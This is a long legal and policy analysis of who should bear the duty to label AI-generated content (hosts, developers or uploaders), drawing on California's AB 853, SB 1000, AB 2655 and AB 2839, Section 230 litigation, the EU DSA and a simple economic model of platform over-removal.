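Whether AI-generated content involves serious misconduct that penalties do not deter depends on what counts as misconduct. Sexual deepfakes and fraud are plainly serious, and private uploaders are hard to deter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), a staff analysis of Assembly Bill 853, gives several examples, but a host could not have helped with all of them. In Hong Kong, a multinational company lost $25.6 million after employees joined a video call on which everyone else was fake. The call was private, so no label on a social network would have warned them.

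Slovakia's 2023 election is a better example. Days before polling, a fake recording went viral in which a candidate seemed to boast about rigging the vote, and he lost. The committee's staff wrote that the audio influenced the election, but his defeat alone does not prove that.

Most AI content is not misconduct, but a general labelling duty covers it too. Knott and colleagues respond that people rely on institutions such as qualifications, broadcasting rules and professional reputations to judge what they read and see, and that AI lets people publish outside these institutions in huge volumes. They do not claim that AI content is worse than human work. Their concern is a reason to tell viewers when content is AI-generated, but it stretches Kraakman's idea of serious misconduct. The first condition is therefore met for a few harms, most of which call for removal, but is doubtful for labelling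 in general.

Knott and colleagues expect market pressure to be too weak to make hosts label AI-generated content, although hosts do have some reasons to do so. In 2024, Meta and TikTok announced AI labels under their own policies, and 20 leading technology companies pledged in Munich to work together against harmful AI content in elections. But a social network has less need to present itself as a reliable source than a newspaper, which depends on readers' trust, and in the United States Section 230 shields it from responsibility for most posts. False content can also increase traffic. In a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter that Chesney and Citron cite, users were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than accurate ones.

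Competition may further discourage hosts from labeling AI content. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had held back an effective detector for ChatGPT's text for two years. According to Knott and colleagues, one obstacle to its release was a survey in which nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it supported detection and a rival did not. A host that labels strictly could likewise lose creators to a laxer one, which is a reason to bind all large hosts at once. The record of voluntary labeling also supports a binding duty. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the AI content it sampled on TikTok had a label.

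**Reliable prevention** is the weakest part of the case. A hoaxer can defeat a duty to read marks by removing the signed record before uploading. Proactive detection could catch some of those clips, but AI classifiers produce false alarms. Wrongdoers can also move to other platforms. TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), two trade groups that opposed AB 853, pointed out that the bill covered large platforms while fringe services were unlikely to follow provenance standards. Supporters can reply that a hoaxer who moves to a fringe site loses most of the audience, but other people can repost the clip on the large platforms without its record.

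The third condition holds better for uploaders who are merely careless. It also holds better for intimate images that a victim reports, because removing them does not depend on a mark. The condition matters less where the host causes the loss of a mark. If a video site's software deletes a signed record during re-encoding, the site can prevent this by changing the software, whatever the uploader wants. A duty to preserve marks is then an ordinary rule about the host's own conduct and needs little support from gatekeeper theory.

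**Reasonable cost.** Zittrain describes three roles that Kraakman distinguished: a whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer turns people away on simple criteria, and a chaperone watches over clients it knows well. Checking a file for a signed record is close to a bouncer's job. The committee's staff noted that the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry coalition, publishes free code for provenance data, and that Meta already used C2PA data to label posts.

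Deciding whether an unmarked clip is AI-made, and whether the AI changed anything important, is closer to a chaperone's job. For that role, Kraakman had in mind lawyers and accountants with a long relationship to each client, which a host cannot have with millions of uploaders. Zittrain doubted that even early bulletin-board operators could easily judge whether users' posts were true. Labelling AI content is easier than policing defamation because it does not require judging truth, but errors still do some harm. The fourth condition is met for reading existing marks, but it is doubtful for detecting unmarked content.

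Kraakman's scheme gives too little weight to the harm to innocent people. Laidlaw (2010) objected in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that the traditional model treats the people subject to gatekeeping mainly as sources of misconduct, although online they also have rights to speak, associate and keep their privacy.

*California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of Senate Bill 1000 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a problem that Disability Rights California raised in June 2026. People with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy may speak through an AI voice. A label on their recordings would present their own words as synthetic and could reveal their disability. The bill's author responded by requiring the hidden mark to state whether the system is mainly an assistive technology. This leaves hosts to decide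 how to show that information without disclosing the disability.

### What Knott and colleagues want hosts to do

In 2023 several of the same researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed that nobody release an AI generator to the public without a reliable, publicly available detector for its output. In their 2024 article, which addresses who must use the detectors, they recommend that the law require social media companies to check all posts whenever reliable tools exist.

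A host that finds AI content would normally leave it up with a clear flag. Stronger measures would depend on the pattern of posting:

- If one person or group runs several accounts that push AI content towards a single goal, the host would remove all of them.
- If a user posts large amounts of AI content only for engagement and advertising money, the host would recommend that user's posts less often, possibly in proportion to the volume.
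- Every user could choose not to see AI content, or the host could hide it unless the user asked for it.

Hosts would also publish how much AI content they find, how that amount changes around events such as elections, and how much they remove. Knott and colleagues raise the possibility of a cap on a platform's volume of AI content, like a limit on industrial pollution. Search engines would have similar duties and would leave out websites that publish a lot of AI material without disclosing it.

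The duty lapses when detection is unreliable. The host would then tell users that its normal checks are impaired, so that nobody takes a missing flag as proof of human origin. This spares hosts an impossible task, but it makes the duty weakest when evaders are outpacing detection tools. Knott and colleagues therefore support the hosts' duty with other rules, including a ban on releasing the weights of the most capable new models. Their plan is best read as a set of connected duties, and a country that adopted only the hosts' part would get much less from it.

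Their top priority is avoiding false positives, because a wrong flag can damage a person's reputation and lead a host to restrict lawful speech. They also want checks on whether errors fall more heavily on some groups. They think text that a person wrote and an AI model tidied up should not count as AI-generated. It is hard to recognise such text with an outside classifier, whereas the model's developer can look at the prompts.

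Knott and colleagues also suggest that moderation raises fewer free-speech problems if a user only posts something that an AI system made from scratch, since the user did not create it. That argument is weak on its own, because people express themselves by sharing pictures and articles made by others. Knott and colleagues limit the argument to cases with little or no human involvement, but a host looking at a finished clip usually cannot tell how involved the person was.

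### Making immunity depend on reasonable steps

Chesney and Citron proposed that Section 230 should protect a host from liability only if it takes "reasonable" steps to prevent illegal use of its platform, according to The Regulatory Review's *Deep Fake News* (2019).

If the false clip of the mayor were defamatory, the mayor could sue the video site. The site would try to show that it had reasonable policies, perhaps a working complaints channel and prompt review. If it succeeded, it would keep its immunity even though this clip had got through. Otherwise it would lose its immunity, but the mayor would still have to prove defamation.

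The proposal would not create a general duty to label AI content. Most of that content is lawful, so hosts would not need immunity for it. But when a court considers an unlawful clip, a label could count as one of the host's reasonable steps.

Chesney and Citron preferred putting the duty on hosts partly because they thought regulatory agencies were badly suited to the problem. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive advertising, and most deep fakes are not advertisements. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has since given the Commission a role, and it avoids this difficulty by defining a specific removal duty.

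Citron argued for reasonable policies again at a congressional hearing in June 2019. Techdirt's *Congress Now Creating A Moral Panic Around Deepfakes* (2019) dismissed the hearing as another pretext for attacking Section 230, though it credited Citron with more care than most of the law's critics. In a later article, Citron and Mary Anne Franks observed that conservatives accused platforms of using the law to silence opinions, while liberals accused them of using it to profit from harmful speech. This difference shows why critics of Section 230 had not agreed on a remedy, since a reasonable-steps rule addresses only the liberal complaint.

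### The supporters' case for AB 853

California's sponsors asked for a narrower rule that was easier to check, requiring platforms to show the marks already on a file. To justify including hosts, the committee's staff pointed out that most people see digital content on large platforms, and that under the original Act a suspicious viewer had to find and use a detection tool. Few people would do this for every clip. AB 853 moved the work to the platform, which can do it once for all viewers.

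The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), which sponsored the bill, stressed that the labels would be factual. The host states where a clip came from, and viewers decide whether to trust it. This makes the duty easier to defend than one that asks hosts to judge whether content is misleading. CITED said the duty was needed because of scams, sexual images and political disinformation, and warned that trust would continue to erode if people could not tell authentic material from synthetic.

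According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports expected the bill to speed up adoption of voluntary standards such as C2PA. Camera makers have little reason to sign recordings if no platform shows the signatures, and platforms have little reason to show them if few recordings are signed. A legal duty on both could break that deadlock. Truepic, which sells image-verification technology, also supported the bill and would presumably benefit from it.

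Marks on real recordings matter because the state can supervise the relatively few companies that make cameras and phones more easily than the many AI generators, some of which are open. In time, viewers could look for evidence that a video is real instead of relying on every forger to label their fakes.

The Consumer Technology Association, another trade group, objected that the legislature was acting before the tools were widely available or fully developed. TechNet and CCIA added that few cameras could sign their recordings, and that they knew of no video camera that could. The bill's author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, accepted part of this objection and agreed to delay the camera makers' duties by two years. The objection is weaker for hosts, since they only have to read data that follows established standards. But in 2025 only a small share of what people saw carried such data, so the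 early benefits of the host duty depend on how quickly developers and camera makers add it.

In 2026, Senator Josh Becker raised a harder problem when explaining why he wanted to revise the Act. He said that visible labels suggest to viewers that anything unlabelled is authentic and anything labelled is suspect, and either inference can be wrong. He was discussing developers' labels, but the same applies to hosts' labels. CITED objected when his bill dropped the option of a visible label from developers' duties, because it considers such labels the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. Platforms would partly address both concerns by showing the origin of real and synthetic material in the same neutral format.

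### Liability for each post or a duty over the whole service

These proposals differ on what they hold hosts responsible for. Liability for individual posts could get victims compensation, and it would give hosts a reason to prevent every case without waiting for a regulator. But hosts seldom know whether a post is harmful. The Laboratorium (2023), the blog of the law professor James Grimmelmann, describes an economic model in which a host sees only the probability that a post is harmful and must pay to learn more, and liability under those conditions can push the host to remove lawful posts.

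A systemic-risk duty, such as the DSA's, applies to the host's methods instead, so the host has less reason to delete everything doubtful. The host can also change its tools as detectors go out of date, which would be difficult under a statute that prescribed one technique. The DSA's assessment must cover fundamental rights, so it can take account of people harmed by wrong labels, as Laidlaw's criticism would require.

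The duty can also reach harms that no single post causes. In a small sample of search results from Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues found that accounts specialising in automated AI content had posted more than 80% of the AI material on TikTok. Each video may be lawful and fairly harmless, but the volume is a problem, and it depends on how the host recommends and pays for content. Liability for single posts cannot address those decisions, but a regulator applying a systemic-risk duty can ask the host to change them.

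Critics complain that the duty is too vague to enforce. The DSA calls for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures but does not state how many unlabelled deep fakes are too many. Companies cannot be sure they comply, and a regulator has to prove that a whole set of measures was inadequate. Critics of Chesney and Citron's proposal make a similar complaint about "reasonable steps", and add that large firms can cope with the legal uncertainty more easily than small ones. Early evidence from Europe gives the complaint some support. Stanusch and colleagues found inconsistent labelling at TikTok and Instagram, even though both acknowledge AI content as a systemic risk, and the Commission's first DSA fine concerned other matters.

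Supporters reply that the law often starts with a general standard and adds detail later. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to accidents for generations without a complete list of precautions. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines already recommend clear labels on deep fakes, a simple standard way for uploaders to disclose AI use, and tests of whether the labels work. A code of conduct on disinformation, now a benchmark for DSA compliance, commits its signatories to detect malicious AI content proactively and warn users. If hosts published the figures that Knott and colleagues want, auditors would have something to measure, and outside researchers could check the figures against their own samples.

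The reply is convincing for features that anyone can inspect. Stanusch and colleagues found that Instagram's web version did not show its AI label, and a regulator could confirm a fault like that in minutes. The reply is less convincing for unmarked content, because nobody has agreed what share of it a classifier must catch or how many false alarms are acceptable. Knott and colleagues expect technical standards to define "reliable" detection.

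Leaving these choices to the host has another drawback. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo studied regulators who make large firms police other businesses. He considers this a promising tool for agencies with small budgets, but warns that a badly designed duty gives firms broad authority without accountability. The DSA tries to limit that risk by requiring annual independent audits, but auditors still need a standard. Without one, a host that reads every mark but runs no classifier cannot tell whether it has done enough.

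## The case for leaving the duty with AI developers and uploaders

Four technology trade associations share many of the supporters' aims, but in letters and statements on California bills they argued that the law should bind the people who make AI content and the people who post it. In 2024 TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 2655, an election law that litigation has since blocked, and AB 3211, a broader forerunner of AB 853 that died in the state Senate. In 2025 TechNet, CCIA and the Consumer Technology Association opposed AB 853. The associations' members have a commercial interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

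### The host did not make the content

In a letter to California's governor, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) called AB 853 "structurally flawed" because it placed liability on companies that did not generate the content and could not adequately trace its origin. The video site, for example, receives the mayor clip from a stranger.

The associations had made this argument in more detail against AB 2655. That bill required large hosts to use state-of-the-art techniques to identify deceptive election material, according to CalChamber's *Coalition Seeks Veto of Election Disinformation Bill Based on Incorrect Assumptions* (2024). In CCIA's *Veto Request Letter CA AB 2655* (2024), five associations objected that hosts cannot know for certain whether someone has manipulated an item. They compared the bill with a California law on child sexual abuse material, which gives hosts up to 30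 days for a final decision, although hosts can recognise known abuse images by their hashes. Identifying deceptive election clips requires much more judgement, yet a candidate could sue under AB 2655 if a host took no action within 72 hours. The associations expected hosts to protect themselves by deleting accurate material too.

A case from July 2024 supports leaving the duty with AI developers and uploaders. Elon Musk shared a video in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called her a "diversity hire", and two days later he said it was satire (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Software might have detected the cloned voice, but not whether the video was meant as satire.

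This is a good argument against any duty to find or judge unmarked content. It is much weaker against AB 853, which requires a host only to read marks that already exist. The 2026 rewording, which GovBuddy reproduces, requires an interface that "reliably indicates" whether provenance data identifies content as AI-generated. This makes the host responsible for reading the record correctly and leaves the signer responsible for its truth. The host also has the control that the Consumer Technology Association said it lacked, because its own software determines whether a record survives re-encoding.

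Some firms, such as Google and Meta, both make AI generators and run platforms. When someone posts a clip made with Google's Gemini on YouTube, Google owns the platform and has the detector for the clip's watermark. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of AI labelling, reports that the methods platforms publicly describe for spotting AI content mostly rely on signals from their own tools or on industry-standard provenance data. But Google doesn't have this advantage with clips from other companies' generators, and a platform that makes no generator never has it.

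The associations still have a fair complaint about how thoroughly a host must search. The law may cover records that a watermark or fingerprint only links to, so a host might have to query databases that other companies run, and a fingerprint could match the wrong clip. The law does not specify which databases a host must check.

### Standards that are still changing

The Consumer Technology Association warned the legislature that regulating before the industry agrees on tools and standards risks "freezing innovation in place". TechNet's *Floor Alert*, from September 2025, added that C2PA was still developing its standard and that a rigid mandate could undermine that work. If a statute prescribes one technique, companies will build what it requires, and a better technique will not count toward compliance. In TechNet's *CA AB 3211 Senate Floor Letter Oppose* (2024), the associations wrote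 that scanning and marking every image might be close to feasible, but that the capability did not exist for video and audio.

That letter concerned a bill that, as the associations read it, would have made hosts attach provenance data to everything users posted. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) ties the duty to widely adopted specifications, so the requirement can change as the standard does. A specification that few companies use creates no duty. The industry also writes the specifications, and C2PA's members include Google, Microsoft and Meta. C2PA kept revising its standard after AB 853 became law in October 2025, and a citation in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) dates version 2.4 to April 2026. This is weak evidence against the argument that a legal duty would freeze the standard, because the hosts' duty had not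 yet begun.

The flexible wording also means that nobody can yet tell whether ANSI/CTA-2125, the Consumer Technology Association's standard for detecting and labelling AI media, counts as widely adopted. The law sets no deadline for a host to support a new version of a standard. It could also entrench C2PA without naming it, because hosts need not read a rival standard's marks until many companies use them, and companies have little reason to use marks that hosts do not read.

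### Content altered later or embedded from another site

TechNet complained that AB 853 did not explain who is liable when someone modifies content after its creation, or whether platforms are responsible for third-party and embedded material. Suppose the hoaxer generates the clip of the mayor with a tool that marks its output, adds real footage of a water plant in an ordinary editor and posts the result to a video site. A local news website then embeds the video site's player on its own page to show the clip.

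The enacted text deals with alteration in a workable way. A host may not knowingly strip a provenance record, but it is not responsible for what an editor did before the upload. If the record survives, the host shows it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that C2PA's format can record later edits as well as a file's origin.

The larger gap is in the developers' duty. SB 1000 does not require developers to mark content that their systems change only by a "minor modification", such as cropping, resizing, converting the file format or removing background noise. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) proposed that a system making such a change to marked content should produce an updated disclosure that links to the original. The developers' disclosure section in the final text, which CalMatters reproduces, has no such rule, so an AI cropping tool that discards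 the original disclosure appears to comply with that section.

The complaint about embedding is mostly valid. The hosts' section covers content "uploaded to, distributed on, or downloaded from" a large platform. It must cover some material stored elsewhere, because the Act applies to search engines, which mainly show other sites' content. But the text does not make clear whether a social network must show the origin of a video that is embedded in a post but stored on another company's server. The company that stores the file is best placed to put the notice in its player, and the legislature could assign it that duty in one sentence.

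### Trying the developers' rules first

When the legislature debated AB 853, the rules it had passed for AI developers in 2024 had not yet taken effect, and TechNet called it premature to add more. By waiting, the state could have learned whether developers' marks were common and readable before making hosts build software to display them. In 2024 the industry associations had also asked California to wait for federal standards so that companies would not face different rules in each state.

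For elections, they preferred laws aimed at the people who publish deceptive material. They supported AB 2355, which requires political committees to disclose AI-altered campaign material. In CCIA's *Joint Comment Letter CA AB 2655 Oppose* (2024), they also praised a 2023 Washington state law that makes the sponsor of a manipulated campaign message liable for failing to disclose the manipulation. Under that law, an intermediary is liable only if it removes a disclosure.

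These laws work well against an identifiable campaign with a treasurer, but they do little about anonymous accounts or private individuals who share a cloned voice. Accepting the Washington model also means accepting part of the supporters' case, since California's ban on stripping provenance data applies the same principle. The remaining dispute is over whether a host must look for marks and show them.

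In California, developers' duties began on 2 August 2026, only five months before those of platforms, and SB 1000 rewrote the developers' duties within two months. That was too little time for the trial the associations wanted. But a longer trial could have made the developers' rules look like a failure when the problem was that platforms weren't yet displaying the disclosures.

Considering the duties together also showed that the original Act did not ensure developers' marks followed the standards that hosts would have to read. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), Senator Becker, who wrote SB 1000, warned that hosts might never pass some marks on to users.

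When the state sought to regulate developers, they raised similar objections. TechNet supported SB 1000 on condition that it be amended, and asked for an exemption for sales to businesses because a developer may not know or control what its customers produce. GitHub, a website for sharing software, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in objecting to the duty to revoke licences, because open-source licences are designed to be irrevocable. The final law lets a developer notify the licensee instead.

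A generator can automatically mark every output, and a host's software can read the mark, so neither the developer's duty nor the host's depends on knowing what a clip is for. If a lack of that knowledge excused both, only uploaders would have a duty, and they are the hardest to reach.

### The burden on smaller firms

CCIA (2025) warned that AB 853 would hurt small companies and new entrants. Legal advice and software for reading marks cost roughly the same for a small service as for a large one, so the small service pays more per user.

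However, the threshold of 2 million monthly users exempts smaller hosts, and those above it can use free code for C2PA data. Developers have had no such threshold since SB 1000, so even one person who releases an image generator to the public must mark its output and offer a free verification tool or link to a suitable third-party one. Binding only developers in California would therefore exempt large hosts while still regulating the smallest firms.

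The associations also argued that user thresholds exempt too many services. They said AB 2655, which applied to platforms with more than 1 million Californian users, would probably not cover Truth Social and Parler, and they asked for duties that every company in the sector could manage. A duty to read existing marks comes closer to meeting that request than a duty to detect unmarked fakes.

Their concern is reasonable for services with many visitors and little money. A volunteer-run forum could pass 2 million users, including those outside California, and would face the same daily penalty as YouTube. The separate rule for model-hosting sites has no size threshold. A penalty based on turnover, as in the EU, would reduce the problem for both kinds of site.

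### What a developer-only regime catches and misses

In the *Drowning in AI Slop* audit, files from Google's Gemini carried metadata, a verifiable C2PA record, a SynthID watermark and a visible watermark. If the hoaxer makes the clip of the mayor with Gemini, developer-only rules produce good evidence of its origin, and a suspicious journalist with the original file can check it. Other viewers depend on the visible watermark, which California does not require and which a hoaxer can crop out.

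A host duty would require platforms to show every viewer any surviving record, but every platform in the audit labelled Gemini's files months before California's host duty was due to start. This supports the associations' claim that large platforms are already acting voluntarily. Files from Kling AI, a video and image generator, carried metadata and a visible watermark but no verifiable C2PA record, and were labelled in only one test.

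Stable Diffusion is an image generator that people can download and run at home. Someone who removes the step that marks its images as AI-generated can make a fake photograph of a mayor that carries no mark, even if the developer complied fully with the law. Requiring hosts to check for marks would not help in such cases.

| Case | Duties on developers and uploaders only | With a host duty to read and show marks |
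|---|---|---|
| Gemini clip, record intact on upload | Evidence exists, but most viewers must look for it | The host shows the origin to every viewer |
| Gemini clip, host's software discards the record | No duty on the host to keep it | The host breaks the law if it does so knowingly |
| Gemini clip, uploader removes the record first | The developer's tool may still find the watermark | The host may have nothing it must read |
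| Altered Stable Diffusion image with no marks | Missed, unless the uploader must disclose and does | Also missed |

Treating a missing record as suspicious could catch the last two cases. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that this would work only if genuine content also carried provenance data and many hosts preserved it. California's rule for new cameras starts in 2028, and older devices will remain in use for years.

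Developers could also make uploaders easier to trace. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding hidden user identifiers in generated content so that investigators can trace harmful posts. This could deter people who use commercial tools, with some loss of privacy, but someone running an altered open model could avoid it. A trace may also fail to identify the uploader. Consumer Reports' *AB 853 support letter for Gov. Newsom* (2025) describes four voice-cloning companies that asked for only a name or email address to open an account.

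Under a shared regime, hosts that display every record will show many more labels, and TechNet warned in 2024 that people may start to ignore labels if they appear on everything. But a shared regime is easier to enforce. The California Department of Justice expected to need two more deputy attorneys general, an analyst and a legal secretary to enforce AB 853, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). A team of that size can upload marked test files to the large hosts and see what they display, but it cannot check every generator available in the state.

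## The free-speech case against platform liability

The trade associations that opposed AB 2655, California's 2024 law on election deepfakes, predicted that platforms would delete accurate posts to be safe. Legal scholars call this collateral censorship and described it long before AI-generated video. The scholars worry less about the platforms than about uploaders, who lose lawful posts, and readers, who never see them.

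In 1999 Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, explained how the state can lead one private party to censor another by making it liable for the other's speech when it has the power to block that speech. Felix Wu, a law professor at Cardozo, argued in a 2011 article that the same liability silences more speech when it falls on a host than on a newspaper. A newspaper can weigh its fear of a libel suit against its belief in its own story, but a host has no comparable stake in a stranger's post. Wu's argument supports immunity only where liability would lead hosts to suppress lawful speech, so it doesn't excuse them from every claim connected with users' posts.

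Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who moved to Stanford, has focused on procedure. She argues that hosts often comply with weak legal demands, and that uploaders need notice of a removal and a way to contest it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), two American digital-rights groups, have made similar arguments to Congress and the courts.

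### A model of the host's decision

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A host is looking at a post and cannot be sure whether it is unlawful. Let p be the chance that it is. If the host keeps an unlawful post, it pays L. If it removes the post, it gives up v, its own gain from keeping it, which is mostly a little advertising revenue. A host that cares only about money removes the post when

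p × L > v

If v is 1 cent and L is $1,000, the threshold is 0.01 ÷ 1,000, so the host removes anything with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being unlawful.

Suppose the post is worth 1 dollar to society, counting its author and readers, and an unlawful post does 1,000 dollars of harm. Removal then benefits society only when p exceeds 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1%. The host's threshold is 100 times too low, even though L equals the harm, because the host ignores the 99 cents the post is worth to others.

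If each of 10,000 posts has a 0.01% chance of being unlawful, on average one of them is. Deleting them all would prevent $1,000 of harm but destroy $10,000 of value. A liable host would still delete them, because it would give up only $100 to avoid an expected liability of $1,000.

A penalty of 1 dollar for removing a lawful post corrects this. Removal now costs the host v plus the penalty times the chance that the post was lawful, so it removes the post only when

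p × 1,000 > 0.01 + (1 − p) × 1

This gives p > 1.01 ÷ 1,001, again about 0.1%. The penalty also gives the host a reason to look at the post. Deleting the post unread costs 1 cent, so a review that costs more than that is never worthwhile without the penalty, but with it the host may sensibly spend up to about a dollar on a review.

Legal costs make the problem worse because a host pays lawyers even when it wins. If one post in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs 100,000 dollars to defend, the expected cost of keeping a post up is 1 dollar, even if it is lawful. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) raised this concern about *California v. Meta*, in which a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling that denied it Section 230 immunity. EFF accepted that Meta could afford to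 keep litigating, but the same rule applies to small services.

The model overstates the host's incentive to delete in other ways too. A host that deletes too much loses users, and a popular account may be worth far more to it than 1 cent a post. If liability begins only when someone complains, the host has no reason to delete posts that nobody reports. The model also shows a fault in full immunity, because when L is zero the host has no legal reason to remove even a post that is certain to do $1,000 of harm. The model therefore supports adding a counterweight to liability, and supports immunity only where no counterweight is available.

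In the United States, a state could not easily fine a host for deleting too much, because Section 230 protects removals made in good faith and the Supreme Court treats a host's selection of posts as expression. The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires hosts to give uploaders reasons for removals, and all but the smallest platforms must also handle complaints about them.

### Why labels do less damage than removals

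Wrongly labelling a post does less damage than wrongly removing it, because the post stays up. If a wrong label costs the uploader and audience 10 cents, and a correct one prevents all the harm, the right threshold for labelling in the example is 0.01%. A host that labels everything above 0.001% is using a threshold 10 times too low, instead of 100 times. However, many viewers ignore labels. If a label prevents only a tenth of the harm, the right threshold returns to 0.1%.

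A platform loses almost nothing by adding a label, so it will probably label content more readily than it deletes it, and its mistakes would become more frequent but less serious.

A host that is unsure how to label a clip may delete it, which in the United States is also the legally safer choice. A duty to read existing marks largely avoids this problem, because the host can check whether a file carries a valid signed record instead of guessing. The problem returns when a host must look for unmarked AI content, as in India.

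The harm a wrong label does depends on the post. It may do almost none on a holiday video, but on genuine footage of a police beating, it gives the officer a way to deny that the footage is real. Even a correct label can hurt someone whose audience takes "made with AI" to mean "fake" or "lazy". In August 2026, Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, argued that the burden of the EU's marking rules falls mainly on people who use AI tools properly. He offered no measurements, but an honest user is less likely than a hoaxer to strip out a mark.

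### AB 2655 and Section 230

AB 2655 covered "materially deceptive" media, meaning digitally created or altered material that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. According to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), a host had to remove a reported fake of a candidate during the 120 days before an election if the fake was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. A similar fake posted earlier, up to six months before the election, needed a label. The host had 36 hours to answer a report and 72 hours to act. Satire was exempt, but the law did not define it.

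AB 2655 let candidates, officials and public prosecutors go to court over a fake that a host had left up, but it let nobody sue over a lawful post that a host had taken down. It therefore had no equivalent of the 1-dollar penalty. Its remedy was a court order rather than damages, so the main threat to hosts was the cost of litigation. The scale also made compliance daunting, since X carries roughly 170 billion posts a year and the court counted at least 866 candidates in the 2026 election cycle alone.

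On 5 August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled for X and the video platform Rumble. The only condition for Section 230 protection in dispute was whether AB 2655 treated the platforms as publishers. Mendez held that it did, because removing posts is a publisher's work and labelling is similar to editing, since a label changes how a post appears on the site. The reporting duty failed along with the removal and labelling duties. He also found that it conflicted with another part of Section 230, which protects hosts that give users technical means to restrict objectionable material.

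The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars enforcement against only X and Rumble. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any service that Section 230 protects, so in practice the law is blocked for other hosts too. The state had also defended the law on First Amendment grounds, arguing that the deepfakes it covers are unprotected lies that cause tangible harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Judge Mendez did not decide that question.

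California appealed in September 2025. It argues that a host is not acting as a publisher when the law leaves it no choice, that AB 2655 does not require active monitoring, and that liability comes from breaking a statute, not from publishing. The last argument is weak, since every statutory claim involves breaking a statute and courts have applied Section 230 to several such claims. X also has a good reply to the monitoring argument, because the law required hosts to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find copies of fakes they had already removed.

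The main briefs in the appeal are dated January and March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, the case page of the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represent one of the plaintiffs. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of large internet companies, filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. So did two free-speech groups, FIRE and TechFreedom (*Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom*, 2026). The appeal was apparently still undecided in early December 2026.

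The outcome matters for AB 853, which requires platforms to show existing provenance data. If any compelled label counts as editing, AB 853 is legally vulnerable too, since its notices also change how a post appears. California could answer that AB 853 only requires platforms to pass on information that came with the file, without judging the post. One trial judge's ruling does not bind the others, but a ruling from the appeals court would bind federal trial courts in California.

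### AB 2839 and the forced disclaimer

AB 2839, a companion law, mainly targeted people who distribute deceptive election media, and it exempted websites from damages. The lawsuit against it is still relevant to platforms because the court had to decide whether the state can require labels on lawful speech.

The lead plaintiff was Christopher Kohls, who used Kamala Harris's cloned voice in a parody that Elon Musk shared in 2024. In August 2025, Mendez accepted in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing the fake Joe Biden robocalls that told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. But the law applied only to certain political subjects, and it punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. It also gave candidates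 and broadcasters easier rules than other speakers. These distinctions triggered strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that it chose the least restrictive means of reaching a compelling goal.

Mendez found that California had several narrower options, such as targeting provably false statements about when and where to vote, or allowing only the candidates actually harmed to sue. He also pointed to fact-checking and to Community Notes, the X feature that lets users add context to posts. He thus treated voluntary labeling on a platform as a reason to strike down the labeling requirement.

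The law exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer, which would have filled the whole screen in many videos. Mendez wrote that this "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, partly because the state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video broke it. The injunction protects the named plaintiffs.

A small, uniform label on all AI content would avoid many of these faults, because it would not single out politics, criticism or satire and would leave the picture visible. But it would still be compelled speech, and Mendez relied on earlier decisions that apply strict scrutiny even to compelled statements of fact in noncommercial speech.

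Montana's election deepfake law also lost in court in September 2026. Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking the law. That case, too, concerned a speaker rather than a platform hosting speech.

### X's challenge to Minnesota's law

Minnesota's 2023 law bans spreading deepfakes meant to influence an election, during the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and while voting is under way. X sued, arguing that the law violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments and that Section 230 overrode it. In July 2025 the court put the constitutional claims on hold until an appeals court ruled in a related case, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

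X pressed ahead with the Section 230 claim and lost on 2 December 2025. Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that the company had no standing because it had not shown that the law threatened it. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her finding that X is "agnostic" about why a user spreads a deepfake. The ban requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X had no evidence that it ever distributed a deepfake with that intent. FindLaw reports that the Fourteenth Amendment claim also failed but the case went on.

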